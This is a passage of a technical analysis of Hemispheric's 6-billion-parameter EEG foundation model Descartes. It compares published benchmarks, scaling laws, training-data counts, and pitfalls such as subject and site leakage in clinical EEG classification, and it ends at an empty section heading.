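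On another task with four imagined movements, REVE-Base scored 54% with a linear probe and 65% after fine-tuning. The same network scored 54% without pretraining, so pretraining added 11 points. Pretraining raised CBraMod's score only from 62% to 64%. EEGNet, a small network from 2018 with no pretraining, scored 58%, better than REVE-Base with a linear probe.

The task closest to Hemispheric's plans uses resting recordings from 34 people with major depression and 30 healthy people. REVE-Base classified five-second samples with 96% balanced accuracy, both with a linear probe and after fine-tuning. EEGNet scored 92%. These figures are limited evidence of a working depression test because all the test samples came from ten people, five in each group. If REVE had misclassified every sample from one of them, its score would have dropped by about ten points.

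### Small models with proper tuning

REVE-Base averaged 72% over nine tasks, compared with 59% for EEGNet. However, El Ouahidi and colleagues took the older models' scores from earlier papers and didn't tune those models themselves. Tuning means choosing the settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the number of filters or the size of each training step. If the older models were badly tuned, the comparison overstates REVE-Base's advantage.

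Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026), in *EEG-FM-Audit*, therefore tuned both sides. They compared four foundation models, not including REVE, with five small models on four datasets. The foundation models had between 5.8 million and 253 million parameters, while some versions of EEGNet had fewer than 2,000. The best tuned model of each kind achieved the following balanced accuracy:

| Dataset | Task | Guessing | Foundation model | Small model |
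|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUEV | Six kinds of event in hospital EEG | 17% | 56% | 49% |
| TUAB | Normal or abnormal hospital EEG | 50% | 81% | 80% |
| SEED-IV | Four emotions, 15 people | 25% | 39% | 37% |
| BCI IV 2b | Imagined left or right hand, 9 people | 50% | 61% | 68% |

The foundation models scored higher on the two large clinical datasets, though only by about one point on TUAB. On SEED-IV the difference wasn't statistically significant. On BCI IV 2b EEGNet scored clearly higher, but only after tuning. With default settings, it had scored 50%, the same as guessing.

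Pretraining did help on the small datasets. When Wang and colleagues removed it, all four foundation models did worse on BCI IV 2b. But pretraining didn't help them enough to beat a much smaller network that was easier to train on a few people. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the main argument for pretraining, that it helps most when labelled data are scarce.

Dataset size may be only part of the explanation. BCI IV 2b has only three EEG channels and two-second samples, so each sample gives a large model little information. A foundation model came out slightly ahead on SEED-IV, which also has few people but uses 62 channels. The number of electrodes in Hemispheric's headset could therefore matter as much as the number of patients the company can find for each disorder.

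The audit has weaknesses too. It searched more widely for good settings, including design changes, for the small models than for the large ones, where such a search would have been too expensive. Its scores also differ greatly from earlier ones. LaBraM, one of the four foundation models, reached 55% on TUEV after tuning in the audit, but El Ouahidi and colleagues quote 64%. EEGNet reached 26% in the audit, and they quote 39%. How the data is prepared evidently matters as much as which model is used, so scores can be safely compared only within one paper.

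Wang and colleagues also tried to find out which signals the models use. Adding noise to the frontal electrodes lowered LaBraM's score on TUEV by 28 points, compared with 10 points for the same number of randomly chosen electrodes. Removing activity below 4 cycles per second lowered the score by 14 points. The researchers take this as evidence that the models rely on brain activity, since epilepsy often affects the frontal lobes and produces slow waves. But eye movements, one of the six categories in TUEV, also produce slow signals that are strongest at the front of the head, so either could explain the results.

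Foundation models also take more computing time to use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ran the same ten datasets through several models on one type of graphics processor. EEGNet needed 5 hours of processor time and REVE needed 81. For a company with $52 million, this is a minor expense that a few extra points of accuracy could easily justify. Hemispheric would still need to show that Descartes beats a well-tuned small model trained on the same patients.

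### One model for many disorders

Hemispheric wants one model to serve at least six disorders. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRiSE-EEG*, studied how compatible different EEG tasks are within one network. They fine-tuned existing models on six datasets and compared the parameter changes each one required. The changes often pointed in different directions, so an adjustment that improved performance on one task could reduce it on another. The early layers processed different kinds of EEG similarly, while the later layers became specialised.

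The team's own model shares most of its early layers between tasks and divides later ones into "experts", sub-networks that process only some of the data. After pretraining, the researchers trained it on 12 datasets at once, with a separate final classifier for each, and it outperformed versions without experts. The result supports Hemispheric's idea that one model can serve many purposes. But only one of the company's six original targets, Alzheimer's disease, was among the 12 tasks. Most of the other tasks involved things like sleep stages, seizures and imagined movements, which are probably easier to distinguish in EEG than depression and anxiety.

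### What Hemispheric has disclosed

Hemispheric appears to have published no technical paper on Descartes. Pennic's article has a heading that promises the model's architecture, but the text beneath it describes the data and the company. Ynetnews printed a company picture of the model's output for thousands of participants, without any figures. Set beside REVE, the public facts are few:

| | REVE | Descartes |
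|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12, 69 or 408 million | 6 billion |
| People recorded | 24,274 | More than 100,000 |
| Type of data | EEG | EEG, behaviour and unspecified "additional information" |
| Architecture | Transformer | Undisclosed |
| Training objective | Restoring hidden patches | Undisclosed |
| Electrodes | Varies by dataset | Undisclosed |
| Test results | Ten public tasks | Undisclosed |
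| Code and trained model | Public | Private |

The phrase "additional information" comes from Globes and could mean just age and sex, or also diagnoses and questionnaire scores. A model trained on diagnoses can learn to detect signs of illness directly, while one trained only to restore missing signals, as REVE is, may or may not pick them up. The behavioural data could also be valuable. If Descartes has to predict how quickly a person will tap a target, it must find brain activity related to attention, which it can't do by copying a neighbouring electrode.

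Publishing a model also lets other people find its faults. *EEGDash Corpus* (2026) describes an attempt to retrain REVE-Base with the team's released code, which revealed a mistake in how the code distributed data. Each of 16 processors shuffled the batches of recordings separately and took a sixteenth of them. The chance that all 16 would miss a particular batch was (15/16)¹⁶, or 36%, so each pass covered only 64% of the data, some of it more than once. REVE's training made 17 passes, so nearly every recording probably came up eventually and the harm was likely small. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026) uses the open part of REVE's data to study which patches a model should hide, but outsiders can't run either kind of check on Descartes.

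Pennic also writes that Descartes "achieves zero-shot generalization", which in machine learning usually means doing a task without any labelled examples of it. A language model can do this because the user describes the task in words. An EEG encoder like REVE takes no such instructions, so researchers need labelled patients to connect its 512 numbers to PTSD. El Ouahidi and colleagues leave zero-shot tests of REVE to future work. Pennic may mean only that Descartes works on a new person without first being adjusted to them. The article gives no results to support either meaning.

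### Is Descartes the first?

Several EEG foundation models came before Descartes, which Calcalist reported as the first "frontier" model of its kind. Researchers have been building them since at least 2021, when Kostas, Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz published BENDR, a transformer with a contrastive objective. The BENDR paper's full title, listed in *Backbone-Informed Adaptation after EEG Pretraining* (2026), already refers to "massive amounts of EEG data". BIOT followed in 2023 and LaBraM in 2024. *LUNA*, which appeared at the same conference as REVE, used more than 21,000 hours of EEG.

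An earlier model from another team, BrainWave (2024), was also designed for clinical use. It was trained on about 40,000 hours of recordings, but most of those came from electrodes inside the skull.

What does set Descartes apart is its size:

| Model | Parameters | Hours of training data |
|---|---|---|
| LaBraM-Base | 5.8 million | 2,534 |
| NeuroGPT | 80 million | about 5,700 |
| NeuroLM-B | 253 million | about 25,000 |
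| REVE-Large | 408 million | 61,415 |
| Descartes | 6 billion | more than 250,000 |

Descartes has about 15 times as many parameters as the largest version of REVE and was trained on at least four times as many hours of data. It may well be a "frontier" model in the sense of being larger than any earlier published EEG model. For language models, though, the word usually means more accurate, and Hemispheric hasn't released results that would support that claim for Descartes.

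## What 6 billion parameters and 250,000 hours can buy

Hemispheric expects brain decoding to improve with more data and larger models, as language models did. Published EEG research offers stronger evidence for adding data than for enlarging models.

### 100,000 people, 2.5 hours each

The company reports more than 250,000 hours of recordings from over 100,000 people, an average of about 2.5 hours per person. One 15-minute session per person would give only 25,000 hours. Hemispheric hasn't publicly explained the tenfold difference, which could have several causes.

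The volunteers may have done longer sessions than patients will. If each visit lasted about an hour, as ynet described, each person would have needed two or three visits to reach the total. Or a small group may have supplied most of the hours. If 90,000 people did a single 15-minute session, the other 10,000 would have to supply almost 23 hours each. The company might also count the EEG and behavioural recordings separately, which could at most double the total.

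A less flattering possibility is that Hemispheric reached 250,000 hours by counting each electrode separately. Ten electrodes recording 100,000 people for 15 minutes would give exactly 250,000 electrode-hours. Nothing public suggests that Hemispheric counted this way, but the developers of at least one other model, SingLEM, seem to have done so. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the training data of 55 models of brain signals, most of them for EEG, and gives SingLEM 357,000 hours, well above Descartes. But SingLEM analyses each electrode's signal on its own, and its total probably includes a separate count for each electrode. With 20 electrodes per recording, it would come to about 18,000 ordinary hours.

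If Hemispheric's figures are taken at face value, its collection has about four times as many hours and people as REVE's, and both average 2.5 hours per person. If the 250,000 hours were electrode-hours, the collection would contain 25,000 ordinary hours, less than half of REVE's 61,415.

REVE's recordings come mostly from hospitals, while Hemispheric recorded both EEG and behaviour as people did tasks. An hour of this data could easily be more useful to Hemispheric than an hour of someone else's hospital EEG, because it resembles what the headset will record from patients.

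### Three patches per parameter

To compare the hours with the 6 billion parameters, it helps to count patches, the short pieces of signal that models such as REVE process. If Descartes used 20 electrodes and one-second patches, the total would be

250,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 electrodes = 18 billion patches

or 3 patches for each parameter.

The nearest equivalent of a patch in a language model is a token, which is a word or part of a word. A common rule of thumb, based on *Training compute-optimal large language models* by Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 18 billion patches would suit a model with 900 million parameters. A 6-billion-parameter model would need 120 billion patches, or about 1.7 million hours of EEG.

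The same assumptions give these figures for some earlier models:

| Model | Parameters | Hours | Patches per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM-Base | 5.8 million | 2,534 | 31 |
| NeuroLM-B | about 250 million | about 25,000 | 7 |
| REVE-Base | 69 million | 61,415 | 64 |
| REVE-Large | 408 million | 61,415 | 11 |
| Descartes | 6 billion | more than 250,000 | 3 |

Descartes has more data than any of the others but the least for its size.

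The comparison with language is loose. A second of voltage contains far more numbers than a token does, but many of them are noise. Neighbouring electrodes also record much the same signal, so 20 patches from the same second hold much less than 20 patches' worth of information. The electrode count is a guess too. A headset with 64 electrodes would give about 10 patches per parameter, and one with 10 would give 1.5.

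More importantly, Hoffmann's rule is for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing power when text is plentiful. Hemispheric's position is closer to the reverse, since computing is cheap and recordings are expensive. Liu and colleagues' survey includes Brain-OF, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 224 graphics processors for 144 hours. At a rental price of around $2 per processor per hour, that would cost about $65,000. Even ten times as much would be a small part of the $52 million Hemispheric has raised, but the recordings could easily have used up much of it. Spending all $52 million on them would allow only $520 per person for recruitment, payment, equipment and staff.

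A company in this position can go through its data many times, as REVE did with 17 passes, and can train a larger model than the rule suggests. But the model learns less from each extra pass, and a larger model is more likely to memorise the recordings.

Descartes's parameter count isn't a record either. Liu and colleagues list a 7-billion-parameter version of UniMind, another EEG model. But much of UniMind's size probably comes from a language model it uses to interpret the EEG, so Descartes may still be the largest model trained mainly on brain recordings.

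### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its data, parameters or computation grow. The usual form, which Kaplan and colleagues established for language models in 2020, appears in Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, as

L(x) = c + A/x^α

where L is the error on test data, x is the quantity that grows, and A sets the size of the error that can still be removed. The exponent α determines how quickly that error shrinks. The constant c is a floor, the error that would remain however large x became. For EEG, the floor would include random noise and any brain conditions that look identical from the scalp.

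Suppose that c is 0.4, α is 0.25, and a model trained on 1,000 hours has an error of 0.8. With this exponent, the removable part halves each time the data grow 16-fold:

| Hours of data | Removable error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 256,000 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4,096,000 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The first 15,000 extra hours of data reduce the error by 0.2, and the next 240,000 reduce it by only 0.1. A company that believes in such a curve can predict how much its next round of data collection will reduce the error, which is a large part of the appeal to investors. But if the curve holds, each improvement will require far more data than the last.

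Hoffmann and colleagues extended the formula to parameters, N, and data, D, together:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the floor, the second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. Increasing N shrinks only the second term.

The value of Descartes's 6 billion parameters depends on whether EEG models are now limited more by size or by data. Descartes has about 15 times as many parameters as REVE-Large but only four times as much data. Suppose that a model's error is the sum of a fixed floor of 0.40, a term that shrinks with more parameters and a term that shrinks with more data, and that both exponents are 0.25. If REVE-Large's error included 0.20 from limited data and 0.02 from limited parameters, its total would be 0.62. Fifteen times the parameters would lower that to 0.61, while four times the data would lower it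 to 0.56. If the two terms were swapped, the extra parameters would lower the total to 0.52 and the extra data only to about 0.61.

Scaling laws don't hold everywhere. Mauricio and colleagues mention models of single cells, whose performance tended to level off as the pretraining data grew. The error in the formula also has to be relevant to the task, because a model that gets steadily better at filling gaps in a recording won't necessarily get better at recognising PTSD.

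### Do larger EEG models do better?

The largest comparison so far, *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), found that larger foundation models didn't reliably beat smaller ones. It tested 30 foundation models and 25 models designed for particular tasks on EEG-Arena, a new set of 57 tasks from 23 public datasets. The foundation models beat the specialised ones on most tasks. Among the foundation models, REVE-Base did better on average than REVE-Large, which has six times as many parameters. The small version of ST-EEGFormer also outperformed its larger versions on most of the recordings that Chen's team grouped by electrode arrangement.

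Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion about size after testing 12 foundation models on 13 datasets. CBraMod, with 4 million parameters, had the best average rank. EEGNet came second with only about 2,000 parameters, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Two versions of BrainOmni, with about 8 million and 33 million parameters, had almost the same average rank, with the smaller one slightly ahead.

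The two teams disagree about how large some models are, which weakens part of Liu's evidence. Liu and colleagues list Neuro-GPT at 0.16 million parameters and BENDR at 4 million, while Chen and colleagues list them at 79.5 million and 157 million, possibly because the teams counted different parts of each model. Both models finished among Liu's top six foundation models, and on Chen's figures they would be the two largest in Liu's comparison. CBraMod would still rank first, so this wouldn't establish an advantage for size, but it makes the lack of any pattern between size and performance less certain.

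By contrast, *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten foundation models on 58 tasks and found that those with more parameters tended to rank higher.

| Comparison | Foundation models | Tasks | Main method | Did larger models do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 30 | 57 | Fine-tuning and linear probes | Not consistently |
| Liu and colleagues | 12 | 13 | Fine-tuning and linear probes | Not reliably |
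| Lu and colleagues | 10 | 58 | Linear probes | Yes |

The evaluation method probably explains some of the disagreement. Lu's main ranking used linear probes, and a larger model usually gives the probe more numbers to work with. BrainOmni led that ranking, but when Lu's team fine-tuned the models instead, the order changed considerably, and two small models, CBraMod and LaBraM, took the first two places. A company building a medical test would normally fine-tune, so the fine-tuned ranking is more relevant to Descartes.

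The method can't be the whole explanation, because Chen's team also used linear probes and found no consistent trend. Another likely reason is the models' age. In Lu's results, a model's year of publication predicted its rank even better than its size did. Newer models tend to be larger, but they also have better designs and more varied data. Testing on 58 tasks makes each model's rank more reliable, but these influences are still hard to separate with only ten models.

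Comparisons within one family of models avoid most of this problem, because the versions share a design and usually the same training data. REVE, BrainOmni and ST-EEGFormer all provide such comparisons, and the larger version did not clearly outperform the smaller one in any of them. This is the best public evidence against expecting much from parameters alone. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, these comparisons are still not proper experiments. A large model may need different training settings, which its developers may not have found.

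A shortage of data may explain the lack of improvement. REVE-Large has only 11 patches per parameter on the count above, compared with 64 for REVE-Base, and Descartes has only 3. Liu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a model trained to restore raw EEG can use its extra capacity to reproduce noise. Text also contains errors, but much less of it is random.

A better experiment would train one design at many sizes on the same data. Xiong and colleagues have built five versions of PRiSE-EEG that could be used for this, with between 9.4 million and 126 million parameters. The largest is 13 times the size of the smallest, but Descartes is 48 times the size of the largest. Even a perfectly regular trend across the five versions would therefore be weak evidence about a model with 6 billion parameters.

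Parameter counts can also be misleading. PRiSE-EEG sends each piece of signal through only some of its "experts", so its largest version uses about 65 million of its 126 million parameters at a time. If Descartes has a similar design, it may use far fewer than 6 billion parameters for each piece of a recording.

A model's training data can also matter more than its size. On a dataset for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy ageing, the main version of PRiSE-EEG, with 41 million parameters, beat REVE-Base, with 69 million. PRiSE-EEG's pretraining data included recordings from a Latin American project on neurodegenerative disease, which may have helped. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Xiong's team fine-tuned PRiSE-EEG on 12 datasets together and the other models on one at a time.

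Descartes may still benefit from having 6 billion parameters. Hemispheric may have trained models of several sizes on its own data and found that the largest worked best. If so, it could easily publish those results without revealing the model itself, and they would be the first public evidence of such a benefit at this scale.

### What more data adds

The evidence for data is stronger because Chen and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They pretrained REVE-Base from scratch six times, on 600, 1,500, 3,000, 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 hours of EEG, keeping the design, number of parameters and training method the same. They then fine-tuned each version on the same tasks.

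More pretraining data consistently improved results. As the data grew from 600 to 30,000 hours, the average score rose by 4.2 percentage points in tests on people absent from the fine-tuning data, and by 6.7 points in tests on people included in it. The smaller gain is the relevant one for Hemispheric because its patients will all be new to the model.

The increase from 600 to 30,000 hours was 50-fold, or about 5.6 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 0.75 points for new people. If that rate continued, the roughly two doublings from REVE's 61,415 hours to Hemispheric's 250,000 would add about 1.5 points, or about three fewer mistakes for every 100 ill and 100 healthy people tested.

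This is only a rough estimate. The curve might flatten before 250,000 hours, as the formula with a floor predicts. However, Chen's score is an average over many kinds of task, from sleep stages to imagined movements, and the pretraining data were also mixed. Hemispheric pretrains on people playing games in a headset and will test people doing the same, so each hour of its data could help considerably more. But for 250,000 hours to transform the accuracy of a psychiatric test, each hour would have to help many times more than an hour did in Chen's experiment.

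More hours of training data can also fail to help. SingLEM was pretrained on the most hours of any model in Liu's list, yet it scored 51% at separating normal from abnormal hospital recordings, when guessing would score 50%. EEGNet, with no pretraining, scored 77%. SingLEM is a small model that processes one electrode at a time, so it probably couldn't use the patterns across the scalp in its data.

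Lu and colleagues found only weak links between a model's rank and either its hours of training data or the number of people recorded. The number of separate datasets predicted rank better. This doesn't contradict Chen's experiment, because the ten models Lu compared differed in many other ways, but it suggests that variety matters. Each new dataset adds different equipment, tasks and people, while another thousand hours from the same hospital may add little new.

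Hemispheric's data are unusual because they all come from one company and, as far as is known, from its own tasks. A model trained on them may adapt poorly to other EEG equipment, but that is a minor problem because the company supplies its own headset. A lack of variety among the people recorded would be more serious, and the company hasn't published their ages, countries or diagnoses.

A simple test of the founders' claim would be to train Descartes on recordings of 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 people and compare how each version does on the same new patients. If accuracy for PTSD were still rising steadily at 100,000, Hemispheric would have good reason to collect more. If it had stopped rising at 25,000, more recordings of the same kind would be a poor use of money.

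### More people or more minutes?

A company with a fixed budget can record many people briefly or fewer people for longer. Mauricio and colleagues studied this choice by training five models, including REVE, on four datasets. They varied the number of people and the amount of recording from each, and always tested the models on people who weren't in the training data. Unlike Chen's experiment, this one varied the labelled data used to train a model for a particular task.

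They fitted the results with a version of Hoffmann's formula:

L = A/T^α + B/S^β + L∞

T is the amount of recording per person and S is the number of people, each divided by its median in the experiment. L∞ is the floor.

For REVE on NMT, a dataset of normal and abnormal hospital recordings, α was 0.01 and β was 0.32. Doubling the recording from each person would shrink the first term by less than 1%, while doubling the number of people would shrink the second by 20%. The pattern reversed on a sleep dataset, where α was 0.80 and β was 0.27. Doubling the recording from each person would shrink the first term by 43%, and doubling the number of people would shrink the second by 17%.

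This is probably because the labels differ. A sleeper passes through every stage several times a night, so each extra hour gives the model new examples to learn from. A person's hospital recording has a single label, normal or abnormal, so ten more minutes provide a clearer view of that person but not another example of illness. Recordings labeled for depression or PTSD have the same limitation.

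Mauricio's team found that short recordings were enough for the hospital task. With about 930 to 970 people, one minute per person in one dataset and four minutes per person in the other gave 90 to 92% of the improvement from the full datasets. The one-minute figure is doubtful because that dataset had only 2.4 minutes of usable EEG per person, so the team couldn't test how much half an hour would have added.

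In a second experiment, the team kept the total amount of data roughly constant but varied the number of people it came from. With one of the two hospital datasets, for example, they compared training on ten short samples from each of 500 people, five from each of 1,000, and four from each of 1,250. The differences in accuracy were mostly small. The clear exception was a small dataset of imagined movements, where training on 72 samples from each of 5 people gave worse results than training on 30 from each of 12. So the number of people matters mainly when there are too few of them. Once there are plenty, the total amount of data matters more than how it is divided.

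Other research points in the same direction for this kind of task. Mauricio and colleagues cite Bomatter and Gouk (2025), who asked in *Is limited participant diversity impeding EEG-based machine learning?* whether to recruit more people or record each one for longer, and concluded that more people brought the greater improvement. Mauricio's team also cites a study of models that identify the picture a person is looking at, for which more data from each person seemed to matter more. That fits the difference between the tasks, since a model has to learn how one particular brain responds in order to recognise a passing thought, but has to learn how people differ in order to recognise a lasting trait.

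Hemispheric's decision to record 100,000 people therefore looks sound. Recording 10,000 people for ten times as long each would have produced the same number of hours and probably a worse test. By the same reasoning, 2.5 hours per person may be more than the model needs. Hemispheric could have spent the 250,000 hours recording a million people for 15 minutes each, although recruiting them would have cost much more. But repeat visits have other uses, such as checking that scores are stable and that they change when the illness does.

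The total of 100,000 also doesn't show how many people had each disorder. If 60,000 were healthy and the rest were split evenly among the six original targets, there would be about 6,700 people per disorder, roughly 200 times the 34 patients in the depression dataset that REVE used. But if a larger share of the volunteers were healthy, or if the company didn't assess them carefully, there could be far fewer people whose data could teach Descartes to recognise PTSD.

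The number of carefully diagnosed patients may determine how useful the other recordings are. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned ten models with and without pretraining, using different shares of the labelled data. Pretraining improved the average score by only 0.4 points with 2% of the labels, but by 8.2 points with all of them. This is the reverse of the usual argument that pretraining helps most when labelled examples are scarce. If the same holds for Descartes, its 250,000 hours will help most with the disorders for which Hemispheric already has many carefully diagnosed patients.

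## Whether the model works on people it has never seen

Almost every patient who takes Hemispheric's test will be new to Descartes. Littwin sees the differences between people as the field's lasting problem. "The same brain signal can look completely different across individuals," he told Calcalist, adding that a model can learn to handle this at a very large scale. These differences are well established, but whether a model can learn to handle them at that scale depends on what it is trying to detect.

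### Why two people's recordings differ

Some of the differences are anatomical. A thick skull weakens and blurs the signal more than a thin one. The cortex folds differently in everyone, so a patch that faces the scalp in one person may lie on the side wall of a fold in another. The patch's dipoles then point sideways, so the same activity produces a different pattern at the electrodes. The alpha rhythm also tends to slow as people grow old.

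Other differences are temporary. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, strengthen fast rhythms, and a bad night's sleep brings the slow rhythms of drowsiness. If the headset sits a centimetre further back than last time, every electrode records from a slightly different area. Thick hair can hold a dry electrode off the scalp.

The stable differences give each person a recognisable signature. Part of it is the background that remains after subtracting rhythms such as alpha. The power of this background falls smoothly as frequency rises, roughly as

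P(f) = A/f^χ

where f is the frequency, and A and χ vary from person to person. If χ is 1, the power at 20 cycles per second is half the power at 10. If χ is 2, it is a quarter. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, removed this background from recordings before giving them to three foundation models. A simple classifier then became 9 to 19 percentage points worse at recognising people from the outputs of LaBraM and CBraMod. With REVE there was no measurable change, so other features must also reveal who a person is.

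Lin and colleagues deleted the signature, the part of the models' outputs that best distinguished one person from another. This raised accuracy by 6 to 12 points on tasks where each person had recordings in both conditions, such as resting and doing mental arithmetic. This method can't work for Alzheimer's disease, because each person in an Alzheimer's dataset either has the disease or doesn't. Deleting everything that is constant about a person would also remove the signs of the disease.

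Descartes therefore has a harder task than Face ID did. Face ID has to tell people apart despite changes such as a new beard, whereas Descartes has to ignore most differences between people while preserving the few that come from illness. It can learn how much healthy brains vary from recordings of more people, but it needs recordings of people with reliable diagnoses to learn which differences are signs of illness.

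### Recognising the person instead of the illness

A cross-subject test uses only people with no recordings in the training data. Many researchers have used an easier test, often by accident. They cut each recording into short segments and divide the segments at random between training and testing, so the same people appear in both. This mistake is a form of data leakage.

Suppose a dataset includes Anna, who has depression, and each ten-minute recording is cut into 300 two-second segments. A random split might put 240 of Anna's segments in the training data and 60 in the test data. Anna has an unusually strong alpha rhythm, for reasons unrelated to her mood. The model learns to associate this rhythm with the label "depressed" and classifies all 60 test segments correctly. But it also labels a healthy stranger with a similar rhythm as depressed.

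Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured how much this can inflate a result. They used recordings from 49 people with Alzheimer's disease and 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. A neural network was 99.8% accurate when they split the data by segment, but only 53.0% accurate, statistically indistinguishable from guessing, when they kept each person's segments together.

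Others have found similar drops. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, tested the effect on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and Parkinson's disease. Lin's team studied a small dataset on chronic stress for which an earlier evaluation had reported 90%. Guessing would score about 50% in every row:

| Task | People | Same people in training and test | New people only |
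|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease (Brookshire and colleagues) | 98 | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Detecting seizures (Brookshire and colleagues) | 14 | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| ADHD (Aggul) | 121 | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's disease (Aggul) | 149 | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Chronic stress (Lin and colleagues) | 17 | 90% at best | 43–50% |

The drop was smallest for seizures, probably because every patient had segments both with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient wasn't enough to give the answer.

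EEG can do better than the last column suggests. Brookshire's team reused a published network without tuning it, and Aggul's figures come from a fairly simple classifier judging two seconds at a time. When Aggul used neural networks and combined all of a person's segments, the best scores on new people rose to 73% for ADHD and 64% for Parkinson's. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* reports almost the same accuracy, 72.7%, for the same 121 children. Some results are much higher. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* reports a balanced accuracy of 93.5% for depression on one dataset, with the test people kept out of training.

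Small groups also make these scores uncertain. Aggul had 15,014 segments from the ADHD study, but the margin of error still ran from 66 to 80% because the segments came from only 121 children.

Brookshire and colleagues reviewed 63 studies, and only 17 clearly avoided this kind of leakage. Hemispheric hasn't said how it tests Descartes. It has more than 100,000 people to choose from, so it doesn't need to train and test on the same people, and an experienced team would probably keep the two groups separate. Even then, the model could still rely on other shortcuts.

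### Recognising the site instead of the illness

If a hospital supplies the patients and a university supplies the healthy volunteers, a model can score well by learning where each recording was made. The two sites may differ in equipment, electrical noise, staff or the age of the people they record. Testing the model on new people from the same two sites won't reveal the problem.

Wong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CRCC*, describe a depression dataset from seven Chinese sites in which this could easily happen. Two sites recorded only healthy people, 334 in total. Three others recorded 296 people with depression and 5 without. A program that recognised only the site would be right about 630 of these 635 people, or 99%. It would be useless at a new clinic, where it would give everyone the same answer.

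Wong's team knew this and reserved the other two sites, which had recorded both groups, for testing. During training, a second network predicted the site from the model's output, and the training program penalised the model whenever that prediction was correct. Together with the team's other changes, this raised balanced accuracy at the unseen sites by 10.7 points over earlier methods. But when site and diagnosis overlap so heavily, removing information about the site could also remove information about the illness.

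The date of a recording can also give the model a shortcut. One of the two test sites recorded its patients in one period and its healthy volunteers in another, so a worn electrode or a new technician could have affected only one group. The other site alternated between patients and healthy volunteers, which prevents this.

Hemispheric collected its data in Asia, Israel and Boston, according to the Australian Jewish News. Iran International, citing Haaretz, names the Asian country as the Philippines. Recordings from different countries can be easy to tell apart because EEG electrodes pick up the hum of mains electricity, which alternates 50 times a second in Israel and 60 times in the United States and the Philippines. *Foundation Models for Epileptogenic Zone Identification in Drug-Resistant Epilepsy* (2026) lists the same difference in mains frequency between two hospitals, along with different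 electrodes and recording conditions, though its electrodes were inside the skull.

Filtering out the hum may not be enough. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested whether the outputs of five foundation models could be used to tell which of two dementia datasets a recording came from. All five scored 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Zare removed everything above 40 cycles per second and put all the recordings on the same voltage scale, REVE still scored 0.999. The datasets also differed in equipment, populations and diagnoses, so the result doesn't show which difference made them distinguishable.

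This doesn't mean that Descartes has learned to recognise sites instead of illnesses. Hemispheric built its own headset and laboratories, which probably makes its sites more alike than two unrelated hospitals. Knowing the site also wouldn't help the model if each one recorded ill and healthy people in the same proportions. But if most of the volunteers with PTSD were Israeli veterans and most of the healthy ones were Filipino, for example, Descartes could use the site to guess the diagnosis. The company hasn't published how diagnoses are distributed across its sites.

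### Checks that would exclude a shortcut

The most direct check is to test the model at sites left out of its training. Hemispheric could train its PTSD measure on people from Israel and the Philippines, test it in Boston, then repeat this, leaving out each of the other sites in turn. Every test site would need both ill and healthy people, recorded in mixed order. If accuracy stayed about the same, the model couldn't be relying on features of the sites it had trained on.

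A second check is to measure the accuracy of a prediction based only on age and sex. Brookshire's Alzheimer's patients were 74 years old on average, and the comparison group was 64. If the ages in each group follow a bell curve, a rule that labels everyone over 67 as ill would be right roughly 70% of the time. An EEG model with 70% accuracy on those people might have learned only to estimate age, which doesn't require an EEG.

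Simple EEG measurements are another useful baseline. Zare compared the five foundation models with a classifier that used measurements such as the strength of each rhythm. On the Seoul recordings, which doctors had labelled as normal, mild impairment or dementia, the simple classifier scored 0.73 and the foundation models scored between 0.53 and 0.68. Zare didn't fine-tune the models or rescale these recordings as in most of the other tests, so the comparison may be unfair to the models. Even so, Hemispheric should be able to show that Descartes beats a classifier based on a few standard measurements.

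Repeat tests of the same people would help as well. The intraclass correlation, which Schupp's team used to compare two visits, is in its simplest form

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

where σ_b is the typical spread between people and σ_w the typical spread between one person's visits. Suppose scores vary by 10 points between people and by 5 points between visits. The ICC is then 100/125 = 0.8, which sounds good. But the difference between two visits has a typical size of √2 × 5, or about 7 points, so a patient's score would have to change by about 14 points before a doctor could be fairly sure that the change was real.

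A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a score based on skull thickness would hardly change from week to week. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each person with themselves over time, where the condition allows it. If a patient's PTSD score falls as the symptoms ease, skull thickness can't explain the change because it is the same at both visits. A new drug could explain it, so the comparison should include patients who recovered without one. Recording some volunteers at two sites, or with two headsets, would show how much of the score comes from the equipment.

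### The 2025 EEG Foundation Challenge

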